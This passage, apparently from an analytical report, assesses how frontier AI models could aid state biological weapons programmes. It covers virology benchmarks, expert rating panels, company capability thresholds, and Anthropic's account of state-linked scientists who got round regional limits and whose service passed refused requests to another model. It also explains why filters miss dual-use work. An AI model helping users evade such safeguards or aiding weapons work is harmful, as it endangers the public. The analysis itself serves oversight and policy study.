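The best-known comparison between AI and professionals is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. It consists of difficult questions about problems in laboratory work, often with images. Its developers tried to choose questions that were useful in practice and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique by Ho and Berg (2025) published by the research group Epoch AI, describes the test as much more informative than the other common biology tests because it targets tacit knowledge.

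When the test came out in 2025, the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms. By December 2026, the best models were scoring about 60%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for that OpenAI model, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 58% in the company's own test.

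SecureBio's figure leaves out questions the model refused to answer and comes from a version with some safeguards switched off. It therefore measures what the model knows, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get from it. Differences of a few points also mean little. Claude Opus 5 scored three points higher than Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test, and four points lower afterwards.

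The questions are narrow, so the virologists' low score does not mean that they are bad at their jobs. A virologist who got stuck on such a question at work would ask a colleague, and the scores suggest that a model could often answer in the colleague's place. A group of virologists who shared out the questions would presumably do much better than any one of them alone.

The test also compares an expert working without AI to a model working alone. A weapons programme would use the two together, and the separate scores don't show how well they would perform jointly. If the expert and the model tend to be right about different things, the combination could do much better than either. It could also do worse than the model alone if the expert rejected the model's good answers.

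Scores are not rising on every biology test. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the virology questions but worse on World-Class Biology, which tests highly specialised knowledge. World-Class Biology probably comes closer to measuring what a well-staffed programme would want from a model.

### Why a trial on novices does not apply to a state team

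Novices fail at things that professional biologists do every day. The laboratory trial tested only whether AI helped its 153 novices complete fairly standard procedures, which a government's technicians can already manage. Experts would use a model for harder problems, so they could gain a lot from one that made no difference to those novices. But if a model mostly told experts what they already knew, they could gain nothing from it, even if it helped novices enormously.

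The figure of 4.16 can't apply to experts. A novice who gets 10% of the answers right can become four times as accurate, but a professional who already gets half right can at most double her score.

It is unclear whether the gain from AI rises or falls with skill. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The best specialists, though, may have little left to learn from a model. No published trial has measured the same AI's effect across the whole range of skill.

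The trials also tested individuals or small groups for only a few hours or weeks. If a model saved each scientist one day a week, the benefit would hardly show up in that time, but over five years it would save a team of 50 about 50 person-years of work. A trial in a well-run laboratory would also not capture the time that bad management could waste in a state programme.

### What a trial on experts would have to measure

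Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot study, listed what a good trial needs. One requirement is a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI, since otherwise the comparison group will do well and hide any benefit. Their own task was too easy, even for beginners.

This problem is worse with experts, who would finish almost any standard procedure with or without AI. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as how long a team took, how many experiments failed first, or how judges rated the result without knowing which teams had AI. For a state programme, the most useful measurement might be whether a team with AI could do without a specialist it would normally have to recruit.

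The Los Alamos team also recommends dividing the work into segments and having every participant attempt each one, even after failing an earlier one, to show where AI helps. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. AI might save an expert team weeks of planning but no time on laboratory work, and an overall score would obscure that difference.

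Such a trial would be very expensive. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/*d*² participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. Suppose, as an invented example, that expert teams take an average of 40 weeks to finish a project, with a standard deviation of 16 weeks, and that AI saves them 8 weeks. Then *d* is 0.5, and the trial needs 64 teams in each group. With five scientists per team, the trial would occupy 640 scientists for most of a year.

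In a cheaper design, every team would do one project with AI and a similar one without it, but the teams would carry lessons from the first project into the second. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should largely give up on statistical significance and aim for detailed observation instead. This is sensible advice for studying how AI helps people, but it is less useful to a government or company that has to decide whether the help is large enough to worry about.

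The task would also have to be harmless, so someone would need to argue that it resembled weapons work closely enough for the result to apply. People who know enough to check that argument are often not free to publish their views.

### How specialists rated Anthropic's model

AI companies can't run a trial with hundreds of scientists before every release, so they rely on small panels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has some of the most direct public evidence about experts. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to work through hypothetical catastrophes with a version without its usual refusals, and then rate how much it had helped.

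The scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which Anthropic defines as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. No specialist has yet given any Claude model a 4.

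A rating of 2 supports the view that experts gain mainly time and breadth. But the ratings are opinions, and people can easily misjudge how much time a tool has saved them. The panel was also small, and nobody did the same work without AI for comparison.

The exercise also allowed a rare comparison between different users of the same model. The specialists rated the scenarios they had developed with it as largely feasible. Anthropic then gave similar instructions to its own science fellows, whose plans received only a marginal rating, with significant gaps. The fellows found that they had to rely on their own expertise to get useful information out of the model. The difference suggests that skilled users get more out of the model, though it may be exaggerated because the specialists rated their own scenarios.

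Another exercise points partly the other way. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

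This result is the more worrying one for a state programme that lacks a particular specialist. However, there were only five teams, none worked without AI, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field. The specialists also noticed a technical conflict that the model had missed. Such an oversight might delay a real project by a year, though it lowers a written plan's score only slightly.

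Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 on some computing tasks. In one, the model had to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform and then propose better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data for the task, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Dyno had already given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and the model performed about as well as the best of them.

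### Why Anthropic judged that it falls short of a top specialist

Mythos 5.1 can match leading professionals on a well-defined computing task that takes a few hours. Anthropic judged that it could not replace rare experts, because reviewers found weaknesses in its more open-ended work. The model reliably recombined published ideas but seldom produced new ones, and it tended to give the same design however reviewers phrased the request. It also accepted whatever framing the user gave it, made overly optimistic plans, and sometimes misreported the findings of earlier research.

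Users who knew how to challenge the model usually caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. An experienced state team knows how to challenge the model for most of its work. Anthropic's list of weaknesses is therefore less reassuring about such a team than about amateurs, because a team that already has good ideas and judgement can use the model for speed and ignore its strategic advice.

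In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that this finding depends heavily on exercises with human participants. It called for larger exercises and new automated tests from third parties. These requests are reasonable because Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests, and the evidence that it falls short is mainly what a small number of people said about working with it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced an upgraded version in November.

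### A threshold that stopped mentioning states

AI companies use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached it. The second concerns capable teams. Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 and has since changed its wording considerably, according to the company's online change log (Anthropic, 2026).

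| Version | Who would receive the help | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons, for example by designing new ones, speeding up existing work or greatly lowering technical barriers |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Help them to produce novel chemical or biological weapons |
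| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Take the place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit to develop and deploy a novel weapon |

The March 2025 wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The February 2026 phrase comes from *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policies. The current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the May wording and explains it in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities. The world-leading specialists number in the hundreds. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

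That last footnote solves a problem with the baseline. If Anthropic compared each new model only with the previous one, each increase could look small even if the total increase was very large.

The other definitions leave out much of what a state programme might want. An AI that helped with assassinations like Project Coast's, or with non-contagious weapons like Iraq's, would not cross this threshold unless it could also help cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The budget in the footnotes is also closer to a small programme's than to the Soviet Union's.

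The most important change is that speeding up work is no longer enough to reach the threshold. A model could reach it under the 2025 wording by "substantially accelerating existing processes" in a state programme. Under the present wording, a model that halved the time a programme's scientists needed would not reach it if they still had to recruit a top specialist for part of the work.

The rewording of the threshold may already have made a difference. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the reworded threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close, though not identical, to the 2025 definition, which was about substantial uplift to moderately resourced programmes. Anthropic has not published an assessment of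 Mythos 5 against the old wording.

Anthropic holds that the May 2026 revision only clarified what it had meant before, and that its earlier reasons for judging that models fell short remained valid. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree. Anthropic's claim to have only clarified its meaning is easier to accept about the February 2026 wording than about the original, which explicitly included faster work. The revision does have advantages, since reviewers can at least argue about whether a model performs like a particular kind of specialist, whereas nobody had defined how much uplift was substantial. Anthropic also extended its safeguards for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to cover more dual-use biology, even though it judged that neither model had crossed the threshold.

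The policy has a further threshold that might one day apply to state programmes. It covers AI that could dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields that affect the balance of power, and weapons development is one of its examples. For now, Anthropic tests only for the ability to speed up AI research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, covering people or groups with low to medium resources.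 Neither company's definition mentions governments.

OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). If the 2025 definitions still apply, OpenAI does not think either model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Like Anthropic's present threshold, a High rating does not rule out a good deal of ordinary help to people who are already skilled.

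OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for High and Critical biological ability. OpenAI has also begun exploratory tests that are closer to professional research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which a model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent new methods in computational biology, and the novelty of each method and how well it works are graded separately.

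Bio-Probe matches an expert's needs better than most quizzes do, because it concerns the choice of experiments. But 21 results is a very small sample, and the test does not measure whether scientists who saw the model's predictions would make better choices.

### Epoch AI's criticism, applied to states

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies, with amateurs in mind. About 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Models had quickly reached top scores on most of the public benchmarks. A low score was good evidence that a model added little danger, but a high score was hard to interpret because benchmarks leave out so much of real laboratory work.

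Other tests were difficult to assess. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the model's users would apparently have needed 125%, and the published description did not make clear whether such a score was possible. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a detailed test could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained all the gaps. They noted that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report low abilities, and that four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

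Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic had been largely right to strengthen its safeguards that spring, because the tests could not rule out that danger.

Sceptics about the threat from amateurs stress that written tests don't measure hands-on skill or the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory. A state programme has little trouble finding skilled staff or laboratories, so high scores on written tests are somewhat more worrying when the user is a state.

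Secrecy is a more serious problem for states. Anyone can read how the Virology Capabilities Test works, and SecureBio now runs it independently on new models before release. But the main evidence about experts comes from panels that AI companies choose, on scenarios that the companies cannot publish. Ho and Berg would place more trust in tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Unlike AI companies, governments employ cleared scientists who know what past weapons work involved and could judge whether a harmless task resembles it.

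## What have AI companies seen state-linked scientists do?

Company tests measure how much a model helps invited specialists, but they don't show whether government scientists use such models uninvited, or what for. The main public evidence on this is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It covers hacking, propaganda, surveillance, scams and weapons work that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no company in any industry had published such evidence before.

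Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutes and their countries, and worries that identifying them could put them in danger. It calls them working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. They got round Anthropic's regional limits to use its models from places where it does not offer its services. None of them used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models, so the cases show what scientists did with weaker models than the ones specialists have recently rated.

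### The five cases

| Subject | Link to a state | Help sought | What the safeguards blocked | Anthropic's estimate of the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military research institute | Writing a grant application, and later editing research documents | Everything to do with the application, but not the later editing | None given |
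| Avian influenza (bird flu) | A "credible institutional context", not described further | Planning studies, analysing data, interpreting results, writing up | This kind of work on stronger models, but not on the weakest ones | Limited and mainly clerical |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Writing a complete grant application | Nothing | None given |
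| Animal venoms | A state-supported research programme | Building a catalogue of venom molecules and software to propose new ones | Very little | None given |
| Toxins | A national public research programme | Redesigning molecules by computer, writing progress reports | Very little | None given |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. This can help vaccine developers but can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

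Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the combination of the subject and the military institute. It traced the request to a service that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the service's operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the resulting documents.

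When Claude refused a request, the service could pass it to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. The classifier worked as intended, but outsiders cannot tell whether that slowed the project.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All the exchanges were with Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block high-risk work of this kind. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

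This is the only one of the five cases with an explicit estimate of uplift. The people who made it had read the conversations but could not compare the researcher's progress with what he or she would have achieved alone. Clerical help can also free an expert to spend more time in the laboratory. The researcher sent thousands of messages to a weak model, so he or she presumably found it useful for something.

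Anthropic says the bird flu project is in its very early phases, but it also takes the case as evidence that active laboratory programmes exist. It bases this reasonable but indirect inference partly on labels in the researcher's data, which suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

The orthopoxvirus application came from one customer of an account that served more than a dozen unrelated people. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans, which can take scientists weeks. This fits the evidence from legitimate biology that AI saves experts time on desk work. However, Anthropic does not report how good the draft was, whether anyone funded it, or how much the applicant already knew about what it should contain.

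The venom project's stated goal was to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But some molecules in its catalogue were related to toxins whose export governments control because they could be used as weapons. The toxin researcher, who also described mostly medical aims, wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague.

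The classifier hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but that these users were professionals working on new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that no filter can reliably separate the two uses, which is its main argument for giving such abilities only to users it has checked.

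Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions. A scientist doing the same work at a university in a supported country would not have broken those rules, so the bans do not mean that Anthropic judged the research hostile.

### About 35 projects in 30 days

Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable and new, so they cannot show how common such work is. A separate search gives a better indication. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

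As Gounder notes, Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many had that potential. "Some" could mean three or fifteen. Dual use is a broad category that would include most vaccine research on a dangerous disease. The search covered only activity the company could connect with such institutions. Its count cannot be multiplied by twelve to get a yearly total, because many of the same projects would turn up every month.

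Some news reports made the findings sound worse than they were. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 or so efforts as involving "potentially concerning activity" and does not mention that most were ordinary science. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the case studies show researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic never claimed.

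*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion about the cases. Anthropic takes them as evidence that governments it distrusts are linked to substantial dual-use research, and that the people involved regularly get round its controls, often knowing that their work is dual use. It does not take them as a sign that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent. Its claim about governments is somewhat stronger than the published details support, since Anthropic does not describe the bird flu researcher's connection to any state.

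### Weapons developers, or scientists who want better tools?

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story, Volz quotes him calling the cases chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also saw the report early. She thought it supported concerns that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

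Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, disagrees. He told Gounder that "it is not possible to determine" how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. The pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health in various parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also pays for research on diseases that could affect its troops. An expert in AI and biosecurity who asked not to be named told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that American and European scientists already have.

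Koblentz's point about natural diseases fits the three virus cases better than the two involving venoms and toxins, which have medical uses but do not cause epidemics that a health ministry has to control. His main objection still applies to all five cases, because he is asking for a connection between the research and a weapons programme, and Anthropic has not published one.

The view of Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, is closer to Koblentz's than to Weber's. He told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but that such work at a military institution was concerning. That concern is a sensible basis for closing an account, which requires much less certainty than accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

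Part of the disagreement is about whether the governments have weapons programmes, rather than about the individual cases. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. The State Department's published finding on China is weaker, recording only a compliance concern. Someone already sure that a country has a secret programme will naturally suspect a virologist at one of its military institutes.

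The other disagreement is about what the hidden access means. Koblentz accepts that the scientists could have wanted to keep their work secret, which can indicate a weapons programme, but they could also have wanted the best available tools for their research and careers. Anyone in an unsupported country has to get round the regional limits to use Claude, whether they are working on a vaccine, a weapon or soil bacteria. Evading the limits is therefore very weak evidence about the purpose of the work, unless users hide more than they need to for access.

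The toxin researcher's request for vague descriptions is more informative, because nobody needs to write a vague progress report in order to use Claude. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 100 of the biologists who use Claude from blocked countries works on weapons. Suppose also that half of the weapons scientists would make such a request, but only 1 in 20 of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a biologist who makes the request works on weapons is

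(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

An analyst who started from 1 in 10, because he was confident that the country had a large programme, would reach 53% after seeing the same request. The two analysts could disagree about the scientist even if they agreed about the evidence. The vagueness may also have an innocent explanation, such as a patent application or a national rule about describing dangerous agents.

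Officials can also count the same suspicion twice. In the venom case, Anthropic mentions international compliance assessments that raise concerns about the same class of toxins in that location, and about the use of AI there for biological weapons. Anthropic names no country, but its description resembles the State Department's entry on China, the only one in its biological chapter to mention AI. If that entry helped make the project look suspicious, officials should not treat the project as independent confirmation of the entry.

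### What evidence would separate them

Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications and interests, their institution and its affiliations, their funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active biological weapons programme. The quantities an institute produces and any work on delivery would matter too.

| Evidence | What would suggest weapons work | Ordinary explanation | Could an AI company see it? |
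|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access to a model | A wish for secrecy | The model is not available in that country | Often |
| A military institute | Links to units that plan or make weapons | Armies also study diseases to protect their troops | If the user shares documents that mention it |
| Publication record | Results in a sensitive field that never appear | The project failed, is unfinished or has commercial value | Only if it knows who the researcher is |
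| Funding and orders | Money or instructions from a weapons organisation | A defence ministry pays for medical research | Only if the user reveals them |
| Production | Far more of an agent than medicine needs | A large vaccine plant | Rarely |
| Delivery | Tests of ways to spread an agent | Some research on protecting people from attack | Only if the user asks for help with it |

No single row would settle the matter, except perhaps orders to make a weapon or tests of a means of delivery that had no defensive purpose. A combination could be persuasive, for example if a scientist who had published regularly stopped, moved to a closed military site and began working with engineers from an arms factory. An AI company might see one of these signs, but a government would need to combine them.

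Among the conventional weapons cases in the same report, Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude to help work out why the test had apparently failed. In this case the company had evidence of the weapon, its purpose and a test, and it named the location. It had nothing similar in the biological cases, where nobody asked for help with delivery or mass production, as far as the published accounts show.

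Such requests may never come, even from a real weapons programme. A government could keep its production and delivery teams away from foreign AI and let only its researchers use it. Their work would then look like ordinary research, and they might believe it was, as many Soviet scientists did when they joined Biopreparat, a comparison Anthropic itself makes. Even an honest answer from a scientist would therefore not always reveal the purpose of the research.

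Anthropic also argues that open malice usually indicates an unsophisticated user, because capable ones disguise their intentions. This is probably true, but if harmless-looking requests can be suspicious as well as openly hostile ones, almost any biological question from the wrong country could count against the person asking it. Anthropic's answer is that context can reveal warning signs that a single exchange does not. That depends on how much context the company can see, and outsiders cannot check that context because Anthropic withheld most of it.

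### What a company cannot see

An AI company can see what users type and upload, along with some account information, but not what they do in the laboratory, what they store there or how people decide what the results are for. It usually cannot tell whether a scientist carried out an experiment that Claude helped to plan.

Much of what an AI company sees comes from documents that scientists write to impress someone. Grant applicants tend to exaggerate the importance of their work and the facilities they can use. If an application mentions a military institute, the institute may be a close collaborator or may only have agreed to lend a room.

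Anthropic also sees only part of a project. A scientist may use several firms' models, run free models on a local computer, and consult colleagues. Nor does Anthropic keep the content of every conversation, which is why it asks for more data retention. An estimate of uplift based on its records could therefore be too high if the scientist would have got the same help elsewhere, or too low if the most useful conversations are missing.

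The published cases are also likely to overrepresent careless users. The toxin researcher gave a foreign company progress reports from a national programme, which a well-run secret programme would presumably forbid. Anthropic's five cases may therefore reflect the behaviour of ordinary state-funded scientists more than that of weapons scientists. But past programmes were not always well run, and some employees of the Iraqi and South African ones might well have ignored a ban on sharing such reports.

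### A new kind of witness

Despite these limits, companies have information that governments rarely get. Many of the scientists who described past programmes did so years afterwards, but a company's records date from the time of the work. Users are also normally trying to finish a task, while Curveball, the Iraqi defector, was trying to persuade an intelligence agency and had a reason to lie. A virologist who asks for help with a data table has less reason to invent the data.

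Anthropic expects AI companies to keep gaining insight into real-world threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It argues that learning of research priorities early could give governments time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. The companies' records may be most useful for helping intelligence agencies decide where to look. An agency with satellite images of an institute and a list of its staff might learn a good deal from a grant application that means little to the company.

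Anthropic has an interest in how people read the cases. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released the report, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO. The report also supports the company's regional restrictions and its plans to check who uses its models' most sensitive biological abilities. But Anthropic admitted that a banned operator returned within days and that its safeguards barely affected the venom and toxin projects, and companies do not usually invent such embarrassing details.

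John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position because people expect them to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. In these cases, Anthropic gathered the evidence, interpreted it, closed the accounts and decided what the public would learn. It named nobody, which protects the scientists but leaves the central dispute unresolved, because no institute can defend itself or produce records that would clear it.

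### What other companies have published

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported by October 2025. He listed surveillance and coercion by authoritarian governments, scams, hacking and covert influence operations. He wrote that such groups were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models.

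OpenAI's later reports cover similar subjects. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a Chinese influence operator, and the *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the promotion of a fake think tank. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concentrates on hacking. Microsoft's threat analysts reported in July 2026 on malware that attackers delivered through hotel networks. None of the three companies appears to have published cases involving state-linked biologists, as Anthropic has.

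Journalists reported the nearest equivalent at OpenAI. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation based partly on information from current and former employees of AI companies. According to the investigation, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. It banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not notify the authorities. The company replied that it refers credible, real-world dangers to law enforcement and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

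Nothing in that account links the users to a state. They also asked openly for what they wanted, whereas the scientists in Anthropic's cases asked for help with research. A company that searched only for open requests would find users like those OpenAI banned but miss most users like those scientists.

The lack of similar reports from other companies is weak evidence that state-linked scientists do not use their models. Other companies may have looked and found nothing, found something and told only governments, or never looked. The company whose model served as a fallback in the chikungunya case may well have received some of the requests that Claude refused, but no other company has published an account of the case. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the attempts but added, in a LinkedIn post that Gounder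 quotes, that "those efforts were voluntary". No US law required Anthropic to look for such cases or report them.

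## Can a state programme be denied access to capable AI?

An AI company can refuse to answer a question, close its service to a country, or ask customers to prove who they are. Companies and governments can also guard a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it), restrict biological data, and screen DNA orders. Most of these measures were designed to stop individuals. A government has the staff to keep trying to get around them, the money for alternatives and, in China's case, AI companies of its own.

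### Filters that read the question

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers as a second check. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models handled 542 questions written by specialists. SecureBio thinks that models should refuse 249 of them to everybody, answer 149 about dual-use research only for verified researchers, and answer the 144 harmless ones for anyone. The models' refusal rates for the first two groups combined ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%.

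An AI model's refusal that ends a novice's attempt may delay a government virologist by only an afternoon. She also has less need to ask the questions that filters block most firmly, because she learned many of the answers in training.

In April 2026 three scientists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours talking to unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On dual-use subjects the models mostly gave general direction without practical detail. SecureBio judged that this "likely limits uplift for novice actors" but that the general direction may still help experienced ones. OpenAI had switched off its separate content filter for the test, so ordinary customers would face somewhat stricter limits.

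A stricter filter would not solve the problem. A filter can recognise instructions for making a known weapon, which are dangerous whoever reads them, but the danger of expert dual-use work lies in its purpose, which the text may not reveal. Suppose biologists send 10,000 requests about a dual-use subject, and 10 of them come from a weapons programme but read just like the others. A filter strict enough to stop nine of those ten would also stop about nine in ten of the rest, or nearly 9,000 legitimate requests.

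The venom and toxin cases led Anthropic to the same view. It called trusted access, in which a company serves only users it has checked, "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". Anthropic would keep filtering the most dangerous content and use information about accounts and institutions to decide who gets the rest.

### Checking the customer

OpenAI already runs several schemes that control who can use its models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations that want to use OpenAI's main models for biology to describe themselves and their plans. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service, after OpenAI has considered their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biologists, only to institutions it accepts, under the conditions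 in *Request access*. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for government partners and developers who work on defences against disease.

A lone attacker would struggle to pass these checks because he has no institution behind him, but a government has real institutes with safety officers and published vaccine research. Many of Biopreparat's facilities made ordinary medicines, and some might have passed a check of this kind. A private company has little power to find out what else such an institute does. Trusted access therefore excludes the suspected governments mainly when companies also exclude their countries.

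Regional limits do cause some problems for a government. Its scientists may lose access in the middle of a project, and each attempt to regain it gives the company another chance to notice them and alert the authorities. Being caught would do more harm to a secret programme than to a student who wants help with an essay, but the scientists in Anthropic's cases accepted that risk.

### The researchers these rules exclude

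OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". SecureBio's results suggest that most biologists would hardly notice them. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless questions, and even the most restrictive answered 75% of them. But the wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous subjects, and people who study infectious diseases ask such questions all the time, so they would be refused more often than these figures suggest.

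Scientists in excluded countries are worse off, because they cannot gain access whatever paperwork they submit. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. That shut out public health laboratories in Brazil and Kenya as well as institutes in Russia. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that applicants also had to show strong security and governance controls. A small university laboratory in any country may be unable to afford these.

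Most of the state-linked projects Anthropic found were ordinary civilian science, so regional limits mainly obstruct work nobody objects to. The BWC encourages its parties to share knowledge for peaceful purposes, and a government can reasonably complain if its cancer researchers cannot use the best models.

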